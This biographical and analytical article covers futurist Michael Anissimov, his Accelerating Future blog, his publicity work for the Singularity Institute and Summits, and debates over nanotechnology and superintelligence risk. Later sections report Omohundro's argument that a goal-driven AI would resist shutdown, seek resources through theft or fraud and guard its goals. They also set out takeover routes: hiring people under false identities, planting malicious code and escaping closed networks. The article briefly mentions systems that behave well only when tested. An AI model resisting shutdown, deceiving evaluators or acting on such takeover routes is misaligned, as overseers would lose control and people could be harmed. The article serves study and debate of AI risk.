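# Michael Anissimov's Accelerating Future blog and his writing on Friendly AI and superintelligence risk

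## Early essays on nanotechnology, enhancement and Friendly AI, 2004 to 2008

Michael Anissimov is an American futurist who wrote the blog Accelerating Future and worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that studied the safety of advanced AI and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. He argued to a general audience that an AI smarter than people would be dangerous unless its makers deliberately gave it humane goals. People read him mainly as a popularizer who turned ideas from a small group of enthusiasts' mailing lists into short essays and top-ten lists. Wood (2008), in *Accelerating Future*, recommended the blog as "a great watering hole" for anyone interested in enhancing human abilities, and a biography at World Transformed put its readership above 100,000 visitors a month. The physicist Richard Jones disagreed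 with most of what he found there, but in *Nanotechnology and the singularitarians* (2008) he called it "an articulate statement of the singularitarian case".

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with the aim of "creating humane AI". It hoped to build what it called Friendly AI, an advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity even as it improves itself. By July 2004 Anissimov was the institute's Advocacy Director, and he helped announce its website *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), which was timed to the release of the film *I, Robot*. *3 Laws Unsafe* criticized Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority.

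Accelerating Future's *Asimov Laws* (2004), an unsigned entry from that May, makes two objections to the laws. The first is that words like "harm" and "human being" seem simple to people only because a human brain interprets them. A programmer would have to supply that interpretation, because the laws don't include it. The second is that the laws are adversarial, treating an AI as a creature that wants to misbehave and needs restraining, when its designer might be able to choose what it wants.

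By "Singularity" Anissimov meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, a sense he took from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Most readers knew the sense used in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, which applied the word to a whole forecast of accelerating technology, with a date (2045) and a spiritual side. In comments under *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 post on Jones's blog, Anissimov rejected the spiritual part and complained of Kurzweil's "futuristic determinism". He guessed in a later comment that perhaps a thousand people kept the older meaning.

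That group overlapped with the transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to exceed human limits of health, lifespan and intelligence. In its FAQ, the World Transhumanist Association thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky (the institute's leading theorist) for editorial help, Anissimov for comments, and Dale Carrico for proofreading half the text. Carrico later became one of transhumanism's more prominent critics. Anissimov was a director of the association by 2008.

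### Ten dangers of nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularized the idea, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology kept a public list of the technology's possible dangers. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, the center's heads, Treder and Phoenix, feared arms races, oppressive government and environmental damage, and thought international regulation might be necessary. Anissimov (2004) added ten items to the list in *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*.

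The essays are uneven, and several concern the environment. The nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas had designed an artificial red blood cell with a diamond shell, and Anissimov reasoned that similar devices could speed up any organism, including its reproduction. Microbes or animals that carried self-copying machines and passed them to their offspring would become "green goo". He thought "grey goo", runaway machines with no biological parts, would be easier to engineer in space than on Earth, because asteroids supply carbon and there is no gravity or air friction to overcome. He expected it to consume mineral deposits and damage structures there, but not to threaten human life. He also thought that impatient nations might strip forests for raw material and that careless deep mining might set off supervolcanoes.

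The item on global warming includes a calculation from the futurist Robert Bradbury. If the planet can tolerate about 10¹⁵ watts of waste heat, an equal share for each of 10¹⁰ people is 10⁵ watts. At ten trillionths of a watt per nanorobot, each person could run 10¹⁶ nanorobots, which weigh about 10 kilograms in total. The worldwide limit would be 100 billion kilograms of working nanorobots, which Anissimov thought people could easily exceed without global restrictions.

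Other items concern what people would become. Factories could mass-produce humans in artificial wombs. Criminals with enhanced brains would get around any restrictions ordinary humans had designed. A single soldier practicing "nano-wizardry" could destroy an army or a city. Religions would collapse once engineers could reproduce biblical miracles.

The tenth danger is a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. According to Anissimov, early AI researchers failed because their computers had about the power of an insect's brain. Nanocomputers would remove that limit. Designers who did not understand intelligence could "brute force" the problem by trying vast numbers of possible designs until one worked. Such a search would not select for kindness, so it would probably produce a mind without the complex goals that people would recognize as benevolent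 "or even coherent". With access to robotics, that mind could improve its own hardware and software at machine speed and eliminate humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else.

He concluded more broadly that only a kinder-than-human superintelligence could manage the other dangers. He said the way to create one was to write a seed AI, an AI built to understand and improve its own design, and to specify its starting state precisely. He wrote that every other remedy would suffer from human error, irrationality and slowness.

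### Checking the numbers

Anissimov put human-surpassing computing power at 10¹⁷ operations a second and expected even a primitive nanocomputer to deliver it in a shirt pocket for ten watts. Humanity-surpassing power would be 10²⁷ operations a second, from a machine the size of a building drawing a hundred gigawatts. A watt is a joule per second, so efficiency is operations per second divided by watts:

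- 10¹⁷ ÷ 10 = 10¹⁶ operations per joule
- 10²⁷ ÷ 10¹¹ = 10¹⁶ operations per joule

The two machines are equally efficient. The larger is the smaller multiplied by ten billion, a round number for the world's population, so the only added engineering assumption is scale. His suggestion of powering it with ten thousand square kilometers of solar panels is also plausible, since they would need to supply only ten watts per square meter.

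The 10¹⁶ figure is the assumption that matters. Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 9 × 10¹⁵ in less precise 4-bit arithmetic, with a power draw of roughly 1,000 watts.

| Machine | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket nanocomputer | 10¹⁷ | 10 W | 10¹⁶ |
| Building-sized nanocomputer | 10²⁷ | 100 GW | 10¹⁶ |
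| Nvidia B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 2.25 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 9 × 10¹² |

Real chips therefore fall short of the imagined nanocomputer by a factor of between 1,100 and 4,400, though "operation" is a loose unit and Anissimov did not define it. The shortfall matters much less for the first threshold, 10¹⁷ operations a second, than for the second, 10²⁷. About 45 B200s reach the first in 16-bit arithmetic, and they draw 45 kilowatts, a small load for a data center. Reaching the second with the same chips would take about 440 terawatts, roughly twenty times humanity's total rate of energy use and a little under half of Bradbury's heat limit.

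By Anissimov's own measure, AI developers got human-surpassing computing power without molecular nanotechnology, by buying more chips and electricity. He had quoted Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who correctly warned that powerful AI might arrive "even before nanotech is developed".

The brute-force prediction is about half right. Today's developers find their systems by search, using enormous computing power to adjust billions of numbers, and nobody writes the resulting goals in by hand. But the search is guided by human writing, and later by human judgments of the system's answers, which could give the system a good deal of human morality. That weakens the inference from "found by search" to "indifferent to people" but doesn't eliminate it, because a search that rewards good behavior can also produce a system that merely behaves well when tested.

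Anissimov could consistently see superintelligence as both the worst danger and the only cure because he treated its goals as separate from its power. The same capability could save or destroy, depending on how the AI started out. But cheap computing helps the careless designer most, so the careful project has to finish first, and he gave no reason to expect that it would. If human error disqualifies treaties and inspections, it should also count against a seed AI. A commenter on Jones's blog made this objection in 2008, saying that singularitarians answer every alternative by pointing out that humans are flawed, but forget that humans will program the AI. One could reply that a seed AI needs people to get things right only once, while a treaty needs them to keep getting things right. But a failed treaty can be followed by a better one, and on Anissimov's own account a failed superintelligence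 leaves nobody to try again.

He also forecast that superintelligence would be "technologically feasible within the next two decades", or by June 2024. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Bostrom's 1998 paper had argued for the first third of the century, a deadline most of a decade later. At the end of 2026, AI systems prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, but none surpasses the best people in nearly every field, and the companies building them still describe superintelligence as a future development. Read strictly, the forecast was wrong, though "feasible" allows a looser reading. Taking Anissimov seriously in 2004 would still have been better preparation for 2026 than accepting the prevailing skepticism.

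### The case for living longer and becoming more

Anissimov wanted the future whose risks he warned about. In *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, also from 2004, he argued for life extension using invented units of satisfaction called utiles. He assigned 1,000 utiles to a five-minute peak experience and the same to the five ordinary days someone would trade for it. An 80-year life with a hundred such peaks then comes to about 6 million utiles.

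Suppose this person considers cryonics, the preservation of the body at very low temperature after death in the hope of later revival. Anissimov put the chance of revival at 0.1 percent and the chance of a cure for aging after that at 10 percent, which makes the chance of both 0.01 percent. A lifespan of 10,000 years would be worth another 744 million utiles, so the expected gain is 74,400 utiles. If paying for the life insurance that funds cryonics means forgoing pleasures worth 10,000 utiles, signing up is worthwhile.

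He mistakenly subtracted the cost from the life of the person who declines, but correcting this does not change the ranking. The probabilities are the weak point, because he called both percentages conservative and gave no evidence for either. At that price, the bet breaks even at a combined chance of about 1 in 74,400, so it would not be worth taking if the true chance were one-eighth of his 1 in 10,000 estimate.

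He then applied the method to a million-dollar donation to the anti-aging research of the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey. The donor pays 2 percent of the cost of a project with a 25 percent chance of success, and gains one utile every five days for each thousand people whose lives the therapy extends. Five billion people should yield 5 million utiles every five days, but Anissimov wrote fifty million. Correcting that error and multiplying by the 2 percent and the 25 percent gives about 90 million utiles over fifty years of satisfaction, well short of the "billions" he announced but still worth fifteen ordinary lifetimes. The calculation counts other people's extra millennia only through the donor's pleasure in them, which is a strange sort of utilitarianism. Anissimov admitted that the results looked "a little odd" and said the point was to convey how much was at stake.

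The same reasoning led him back to AI. He reasoned that life extension is worthless if humanity dies out first, so he turned to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. He ranked four by probability and severity over the next 30 years, from lowest to highest: an engineered virus, nuclear war, nanotechnology, and "human-indifferent superintelligence". He still ranked superintelligence as the top risk in 2011.

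In July 2007, Anissimov published *Top Ten Transhumanist Technologies*, which ranked artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, first. The rest of the list, in order, was mind uploading, megascale engineering, molecular manufacturing, self-replicating robots, cybernetics, space colonization, gene therapy, virtual reality and cryonics. Econlib (2007), an economics blog, quoted the list the following month and credited it to the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks that had republished it.

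The entry's argument for AGI rests on functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of information processing and could run on something other than neurons. Anissimov added that IBM's Blue Gene/P supercomputer, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, had already passed the human brain by many estimates. Three years earlier he had used a threshold a hundred times higher. If the lower estimate was right, dangerous AI had never needed nanocomputers. Most of the entry is exuberant, and in it Anissimov describes much of the solar system's matter becoming conscious. He warns only in two sentences at the end that an AI without "empathic values" could lead to "the doom of all".

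Anissimov argued that enhancing people would continue what they already do, since clothing was already a step toward the cyborg and cochlear implants were another. He expected upgrades to begin as treatments for the disabled and spread to everyone else. He answered the worry that the enhanced would leave others behind by arguing that the economy would grow so much that the poorest people of the future would be better off than the richest of 2007. That is hard to reconcile with the 2004 essay, in which a single enhanced soldier could torture a city. In a companion list, *Top Ten Cybernetic Upgrades Everyone Will Want*, he expected artificial antibodies, superhuman strength and personal flight by 2050, with superintelligence and immortality at the top.

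Carrico mocked this program as "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance". Anissimov replied that the phrase perfectly summarized what people want and need. In *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009), Carrico answered that such aspirations are not the kind of thing anyone achieves, however good the engineering.

### The dispute with Richard Jones

In his 2007 list, Anissimov called it "quite certain" that someone will eventually build any technology that is physically possible and obviously useful. In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a skeptical special report on the Singularity, in which *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (Jones, 2008) challenged the predictions about nanotechnology.

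He started with the number of atoms involved. A human cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells, so building a pancreas means placing about 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. A single tool placing a million atoms a second would need about 250 billion years. Drexler proposed having molecular machines multiply, or work in vast numbers on tiny production lines. Living cells seem to show that this can be done, since their ribosomes read instructions and assemble proteins. Jones accepted the example but denied that it helped Drexler, whose machines were made of rigid gears and cogs. The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes his reasons at length. Inside a cell, water behaves like molasses, molecules batter everything at random, and surfaces stick together. Proteins would clog a nanorobot's gears. If rigid machines worked only in a cold vacuum, their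 economic importance would be "virtually nil".

Anissimov had suspected bias before the articles appeared, and at first he accused Jones of an ulterior motive. He later withdrew the accusation and apologized. In a longer reply on Accelerating Future, which Jones quotes, he argued that nobody still believed nanotechnology would produce "a Stradivarius or a steak" on demand, and that biology was proof that tiny machines could travel the body and do useful work. He added that Drexler had already considered the difficulties in his technical book *Nanosystems*, and that a cold vacuum need not be expensive if nanomachines could make the refrigerators and pumps for the price of raw materials.

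Drexler had written that assemblers would let people build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Jones argued that biological machines work because they exploit the random motion and stickiness that would defeat gears, so their existence is little evidence that gears would work. He also argued that the price of advanced machinery mostly reflects the research behind it, and that research costs in the semiconductor industry had kept rising. Anissimov responded that chip-making equipment is expensive because it cannot copy itself, whereas machines that replicate from sunlight and common materials would cost very little. Such machines would spread the cost of research over an enormous number of copies, but his argument assumes that they are feasible, which was in dispute.

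Anissimov retreated to a modest position on the physics, saying that mechanical nanotechnology was "probably possible" and that nobody had enough information for a definite judgment. Jones asked, "why is what you feel an argument?" He wrote that fifteen years of research had shown how biological nanomachines work, and that they do not work on mechanical principles.

Anissimov's side had better technical advocates. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, told Spectrum that Jones had listed known research challenges, "not showstoppers". They said that gears would sit in sealed housings, away from proteins, and that suitably matched surfaces could slide with almost no friction. Jones, in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* (2009), replied that a sealed computer chip exchanges only electrical signals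 with the outside, while a medical nanorobot must let some molecules in and keep all others out. He had seen no convincing design for the port. He conceded that none of his objections proved the machines impossible, but wrote that "what is not forbidden by the laws of physics is not necessarily likely", which directly contradicts the principle behind Anissimov's list.

Jones has been closer to right so far, since nobody has built a nanofactory. The idea still came up in arguments about AI. For example, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines Yudkowsky's scenario in which a hostile AI kills everyone with self-replicating diamond-like machines.

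In 2004 Anissimov had argued that careless designers would reach superintelligence through cheap nanocomputers. By 2008 he was prepared to defend his claim about AI without them, and he told Jones that molecular nanotechnology and runaway intelligence enhancement were "two entirely distinct things". Jones's points about Brownian motion and sticky proteins therefore did not apply to the AI claim.

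## Publicizing the Singularity Institute and its Summits, 2006 to 2012

When Anissimov argued with Jones in 2008, he had already spent six years helping the Singularity Institute. He volunteered for two years before it made him Advocacy Director on April 7, 2004. In a newsletter that May, the Singularity Institute (2004) described the job as representing it at conferences, approaching other communities, and writing about its mission for a wider audience. He became media director in early 2009, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Issa Rice, who compiled the timeline, could not tell whether Anissimov had left in between or only changed positions.

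The executive director of the institute (now known as MIRI), Tyler Emerson, left, and Michael Vassar, who came from an online music licensing firm, became president that February. Vassar had not yet gathered his papers in one place, so he sent readers of MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009) to the archive on Anissimov's website. In December, Anissimov used the institute's blog to announce The Uncertain Future, a site where visitors could turn their guesses about technology into a consistent set of probabilities.

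He was also a fundraiser for the Lifeboat Foundation, which had republished his top-ten list. The podcaster Socrates (2010), in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, introduced him as holding both jobs and writing the blog, and they discussed the institute and its next conference. According to the introduction, Anissimov had briefed representatives of the US Navy and spoken informally with reporters at The New York Times, the Financial Times and The Guardian.

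### The blog's readers and guests

Anissimov started the blog in 2006 on a website that already carried his essays. Writing more than 1,600 short factual articles for the question-and-answer site wiseGEEK gave him practice in writing for general readers.

The blog's readership figures come from Anissimov's biographies. Cobb (2009), in *October 21, 2009 Episode*, reported over 4 million visits, and Socrates reported over 6 million the following June. That increase of about 2 million in eight months averages 250,000 visits a month, which is consistent with the 100,000 monthly visitors in the World Transformed biography if each visited two or three times a month. But all the figures appear to come from Anissimov himself, and visit counts don't show how long people stayed.

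The site also published other people's work. In November 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro led a session at a Foresight Institute weekend where participants designed the year 2030. Accelerating Future hosted an edited transcript with his slides. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) set out the argument from that session formally a few months later.

Omohundro assumed an AI that picks whichever action best serves its goals. Suppose its only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. If someone switches it off, it wins none, so it has a reason to stop them, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. More energy and computers would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them, and it would consider theft and fraud unless its designers had built in respect for property. It would also protect its goal from change, because a future version with a different goal would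 win fewer games. He concluded that designers need to choose an AI's goals before it becomes powerful. He also suggested that AIs could police one another under something like a constitution.

This gave Anissimov's readers a step-by-step argument for why an AI with a harmless goal would get in people's way, which his 2004 essay on nanotechnology had mostly lacked. The argument works best for goals that cover the indefinite future, because an AI whose goal concerns only the current board game has little reason to influence what happens afterward.

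The talk also points to a likely source for the 10¹⁶ operations per joule that Anissimov had assumed for his nanocomputers. Omohundro took from Drexler's *Nanosystems* a design for a mechanical processor, which nobody has built, that would perform 10⁹ operations a second on about 60 nanowatts, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

The Singularity Institute in turn publicized his blog, summarizing two of his replies to well-known skeptics in its *December 2012 Newsletter*. The biologist P.Z. Myers had said of whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's workings into a computer, "It won't work. It can't." Anissimov agreed with Myers about scanning a live brain with current technology, but answered that the term covers many other ways of scanning a brain. His other post disputed the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that slow experiments would hold back even a very intelligent AI.

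### Who started the Singularity Summit?

The Singularity Summit was the institute's annual conference, held seven times between 2006 and 2012. According to the World Transformed biography, Anissimov "co-created the concept" in 2005, when he was 21. Other accounts leave him out. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as founders. Singularity University (2012), a school that Kurzweil co-founded, credited the institute at the start of a press release and Kurzweil and Thiel further down. Popular accounts often list Yudkowsky as a founder too.

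The evidence about who organized the conferences is better. In *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha (2009), who spoke at that Summit, thanked its organizers. He listed Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis as the most notable, and did not mention Anissimov. Cobb interviewed Vassar and Anissimov together as organizers of the 2009 Summit, but described Vassar as the one responsible for it.

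The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong lists Anissimov as a co-organizer of the Summit from 2009 to 2012. The edit log of its page *Michael Anissimov* suggests that he added this himself, from an account in his name. Timelines lists Amy Willey, who had joined the institute as an intern and uncovered an embezzlement there, as executive producer from 2010 to 2012. When the institute gave up the Summit in 2012, its newsletter singled out Vassar and Willey for thanks.

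Anissimov almost certainly helped to organize the 2009 Summit, and probably the three after it, in a supporting role. The only source for the 2005 claim is his biography. The claim is plausible, since he already worked for the institute, and a staff idea could easily have needed a famous author and a rich investor before it became a conference.

### The conferences and their press

| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
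|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2006 | Stanford University | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter, Bill McKibben |
| September 8–9, 2007 | San Francisco Bay Area | Peter Norvig, Rodney Brooks, Steve Omohundro |
| October 25, 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, Esther Dyson, Intel's Justin Rattner |
| October 3–4, 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Aubrey de Grey |
| August 14–15, 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi |
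| October 15–16, 2011 | New York | Ken Jennings, Max Tegmark, Tyler Cowen |
| October 13–14, 2012 | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Temple Grandin |

The organizers also invited skeptics. In 2008 Kurzweil debated the science writer John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, the magazine that had published Jones's attack on nanotechnology four months earlier. Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, which became a leading AI company. They met Thiel through the Summit, and his venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. The Summit thus helped DeepMind get funding, although the organizers feared careless AI development.

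Friendly AI, the institute's own concern, took up little of the 2011 Summit's program. MIRI's page lists 24 sessions, and only Yudkowsky's, on open problems in Friendly AI, has the term in its title. But in the closing talk of the first day, the cosmologist Max Tegmark put the chance of human extinction in any coming decade at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, counting a bad superintelligence among the causes. Wood (2011) reported in *Human regeneration* that Tegmark gave humanity a D-minus for its attention to such risks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, promised on stage the same day to match donations made to the institute that weekend, up to $100,000.

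The institute's publicity was broader still. Its July 2009 press release, *The Singularity Summit* (2009), described a conference about "increasing intelligence and accelerating change", listed Kurzweil first among the speakers, and named Vassar as the contact, although the institute had a media director. The 2011 release, which Wood reprinted, opened with the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and listed Yudkowsky last among the speakers.

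Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported that more than 800 people paid $498 each to spend a weekend at the New York Summit with "well-known tech soothsayers". It identified the institute as the organizer and noted that Thiel had given it more than $100,000. The article called Kurzweil the Singularity's "main man" and reported his prediction that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2029, adding that others expected it to take another 40 to 100 years. Anissimov had spent 2008 trying to separate his own sense of "Singularity" from dated forecasts like these.

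A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, was in the same hall. He or she called a talk about a technical roadmap "a hodgepodge" and dismissed one on DNA as a sidetrack from the broader subject. Wood, a sympathetic visitor to the 2008 and 2009 Summits, also admitted that some presentations were poor but thought the good ones far outweighed them. He especially enjoyed arguing with the other attendees.

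Anissimov's biography credits his "tenure" with coverage of the institute in eight publications and broadcasters, including Forbes, The New York Times, NPR and Playboy, and with a front-page article in TIME. TIME did cover the 2010 Summit, in a February 2011 cover story headlined "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", a date that came from Kurzweil. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes Vassar's blunter view that you and everyone you love will either "be killed by robots" or live forever. Reporters came mainly for Kurzweil, and it is hard to tell how much of the coverage Anissimov brought in through his work as media director and his popular blog.

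On December 6, 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute name and the singularity.org domain. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, explained that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000 and that a new name would end the confusion between the two organizations. Anissimov, who was working for the institute at the time of the sale, had guessed in 2008 that about a thousand people still used the older meaning.

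Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of building a movement had been "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and that there were now enough qualified researchers to hire if the institute could afford them. He put most of the money from the Summit's sale into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. He named the Summit and Less Wrong, the community site Yudkowsky had founded in 2009, among the programs that had built the movement. The institute had earlier called Less Wrong a key venue for recruitment. Accelerating Future may have sent people to Less Wrong, but the institute did not single out the blog. Anissimov left the following month, with the Summit sold and publicity no longer a priority.

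### Arguments over transhumanism

The blog attracted critics who were more concerned with what Anissimov wanted from computers than with the computers themselves. Anissimov accepted Carrico's mocking phrase "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance" as a fair statement of his aims, and added that these were "seemingly inevitable" unless civilization destroyed itself or fell under a global fundamentalist dictatorship. He asked "why not try?" even though there was no guarantee of reaching them in one lifetime.

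Carrico answered in 2009 that if the goals just meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, almost everyone already supported them, and nobody needed a movement to do so. If they meant something else, he argued, the movement couldn't claim the credibility of doctors and engineers. He thought that professing such goals mainly signaled membership in a subculture and didn't help anyone working on a real disease or security flaw.

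The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because research on aging itself, rather than on one disease at a time, is recognizably medicine, yet general support for medicine doesn't settle whether to fund it. Carrico had a stronger point about "inevitable". Anissimov had complained of Kurzweil's "futuristic determinism" only a year earlier, and if something is going to happen anyway, it is unclear what trying adds.

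Carrico also denied that Yudkowsky was a leader in any real field, and said that serious peer-reviewed publications did not cite people like him. This became harder to maintain in December 2009, when, according to Timelines, the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit. The Summit may not have led to the textbook's mention of Friendly AI, but the institute had reached at least one person who trained AI researchers.

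The New Atlantis kept up its criticism the longest. Charles Rubin and Ari Schulman founded its blog, Futurisms. They regarded futurists as a fringe worth answering because, in their words quoted in First Things' *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity*, futurists were "not unconnected to the central aims of the modern scientific project". The page for The New Atlantis' *There Is No ‘Undo’ Button for the Singularity* lists fifteen results for Anissimov. Some dispute his claim that we are all transhumanists now, which is related to his argument that clothing was already a step toward the cyborg.

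He accepted some of their criticism. In one post he described a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited Futurisms, particularly an essay by Rubin, with prompting him. The New Atlantis welcomed the concession but mocked his complaint that the human body's inability to withstand rifle bullets was "unacceptable". He had criticized his own side before. In 2008 Wood recommended a post in which Anissimov "gently and thoughtfully" chided careless advocates of the Singularity.

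Anissimov handled another exchange badly. After malware infected his blog's server, Futurisms, The New Atlantis's blog, used the incident to question whether transhumanists were as cautious as they claimed. Anissimov replied, "I don't know jack about viruses or how they come about", and joked that the journal would next cite his malware as proof that the Singularity would never happen. According to The New Atlantis, he then deleted a reader's comment defending the journal, removed the joke, and finally deleted the whole post, all without telling readers.

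The journal's blogger, a computer science graduate, argued that nobody who understood software verification would believe that complex software could be guaranteed to be "friendly" when engineers could not reliably keep malware off a simple blog. This was a fair point about Anissimov's expertise but a weaker objection to Friendly AI, because the institute's warning also began from the difficulty of making a powerful AI safe. The New Atlantis argued that people should choose not to build such an AI. Anissimov thought that giving up a technology was infeasible because someone would develop it anyway, so he wanted careful people to develop it first.

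In 2011 the science fiction writer Charles Stross published an essay doubting the Singularity and suggesting there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily. The day before he replied to Stross, Anissimov had asked his readers to give at least 5 percent of their income to a network for reducing existential risk, or to find jobs through it. One commenter compared him to Harold Camping, a radio preacher who had predicted that the world would end that year.

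In his reply to Stross, Anissimov wrote that he and his allies would do "whatever it takes, within reason" for a good outcome, and that governments would not stop them: "If one country shuts us down, we go to another country." He said they wanted self-improving AIs and would build them whether Stross liked it or not. The New Atlantis called this "the logic of crusading totalitarianism" and predicted that "within reason" would come to mean by any means necessary.

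That reads too much into a blog post, since moving abroad is hardly violence. But the post weakens Anissimov's case against regulation. He held that a ban would fail because determined developers would get around it, and in the post he promised to do so himself. He also believed that a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, which is ordinarily a reason for outsiders to check the work.

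## The argument that superintelligence is the greatest threat, 2010 to 2011

Anissimov explained why a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone in a January 2011 post on Accelerating Future, "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity". Munkittrick (2011), in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, quoted long passages from it in order to disagree, and other critics quoted a few more. Pieced together from those quotations, the argument has five premises:

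1. Intelligence is the most powerful force anyone knows of, so a more intelligent kind of being threatens the less intelligent, as modern humans threatened other hominids.
2. An AGI could copy itself onto any available computer, work around the clock, improve its own design and run experiments far faster than human scientists. It could then invent technology that reproduces itself, such as nanomachines or robots made of carbon from the air.
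3. Common-sense morality feels obvious to people but is extremely complex, so an AGI will lack it unless someone does the hard work of programming it in.
4. Certain drives will emerge in advanced AIs "almost regardless of their initial programming".
5. People can live only in narrow conditions. They would die if an AGI altered the atmosphere or changed surface temperatures by more than a few dozen degrees, and artificial organisms could destroy the biosphere by outcompeting natural life.

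He concluded that a powerful AGI could ruin or end human life by accident, "simply by not taking our preferences into account".

The argument depends mostly on its claims about self-improvement and morality, because an AI would pose no threat if it stayed weak or shared human morality. It is hard to dispute that people need a narrow range of conditions, and this explains why indifference alone could be fatal. The comparison with other hominids adds little. Greg Fish, a programmer, objected in a reply on World of Weird Things, *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), that modern humans interbred with the Neanderthals and did not simply eliminate them. He was right, but the correction is not very comforting, because the Neanderthals still disappeared as a people.

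The premise about morality is incomplete. Human language is also extremely complex, yet today's AI systems learned it from human writing, along with a good deal about morality. Anissimov therefore needed to add that an AI could learn what people value and still not act on it. The title's claim needs more support too, because calling something the single biggest threat requires comparing it with nuclear war and engineered disease, and the five premises include no such comparison.

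### How would an AI get hands?

Munkittrick, a recent bioethics graduate writing for Discover magazine, noticed that he grew skeptical whenever the post described an AGI doing something. He asked how it would remove the atmosphere. He argued that software on a closed network would stay there, and that even software that had infected every computer in the world would have no access to physical reality. In the *Terminator* films, the AI Skynet can attack only because the military connects it directly to the military network and to armed robots. An AI that launched the world's nuclear missiles would also destroy the infrastructure that powered it. He called it "preposterous" that an AGI would con the scientists who had helped program it, and argued that even if it did, a few gullible people could not give it an economy that ran without human labor.

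He added details in the comments when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished the article. According to Munkittrick, an AGI would lack resources, bodies and power. He argued that mining metals takes human labor over vast distances, and that a car cannot steer itself or fill its own tank. He also argued that people can cut power stations off from the grid, and that the stations soon fail without maintenance. The car example is dated because driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, though people still build and service them.

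One commenter answered that he already earned good money by sitting at a computer, and could do it under a false identity. A superintelligent AI could do the same and, without having to fool anyone, pay people to act for it and eventually to build it robot bodies. Another commenter mentioned the "flash crash" of the previous year, when trading programs helped knock about 700 points off the Dow Jones index in minutes.

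Anissimov's reply about money, a subject he returned to in a 2014 book chapter, addresses the AI's lack of hands but not its dependence on people. An AI that buys labor and electricity needs a working economy, so it has a strong reason to keep people alive until machines can replace them. Munkittrick's objection is therefore more a reason to expect the danger later than to rule it out. He conceded that a highly automated world full of networked robots would pose "a different kind of threat", but thought it was a long way off.

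He also said that Anissimov's case depended on a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A commenter replied that the post contained no claim about speed, and that an AI with conflicting goals would be a great threat whether it took days or years to become powerful. Speed still matters because a slow rise gives people time to notice trouble and respond, but the conclusion can hold without a hard takeoff if people fail to use that time.

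An AI could also do harm without being able to run an economy. For example, one with internet access could submit malicious code to a software project and use fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, so the lack of a body is less of a limit than Munkittrick thought. But someone would first have to connect the AI to the internet, and even an AI that could do this might be unable to escape a closed network or to support itself with money, hired workers and its own electricity.

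### Who chooses an AI's motives?

Anissimov had quoted Omohundro's warning that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless someone designed it very carefully. Fish disagreed. He argued that a robot's chess program runs on top of several layers of other software and can't reach its power settings unless a programmer tells it how. Without such instructions, he wrote, people could always switch the machine off, and he would be more afraid of the programmer than of the robot.

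Fish is right about a program that only searches for chess moves. But Omohundro meant a machine that chooses actions by predicting their effects on the world. Such a machine could resist being switched off, even without instructions to do so, if it could work out what the switch does and had some way to interfere. Omohundro chose a bad example, because an ordinary chess program needs no knowledge of switches.

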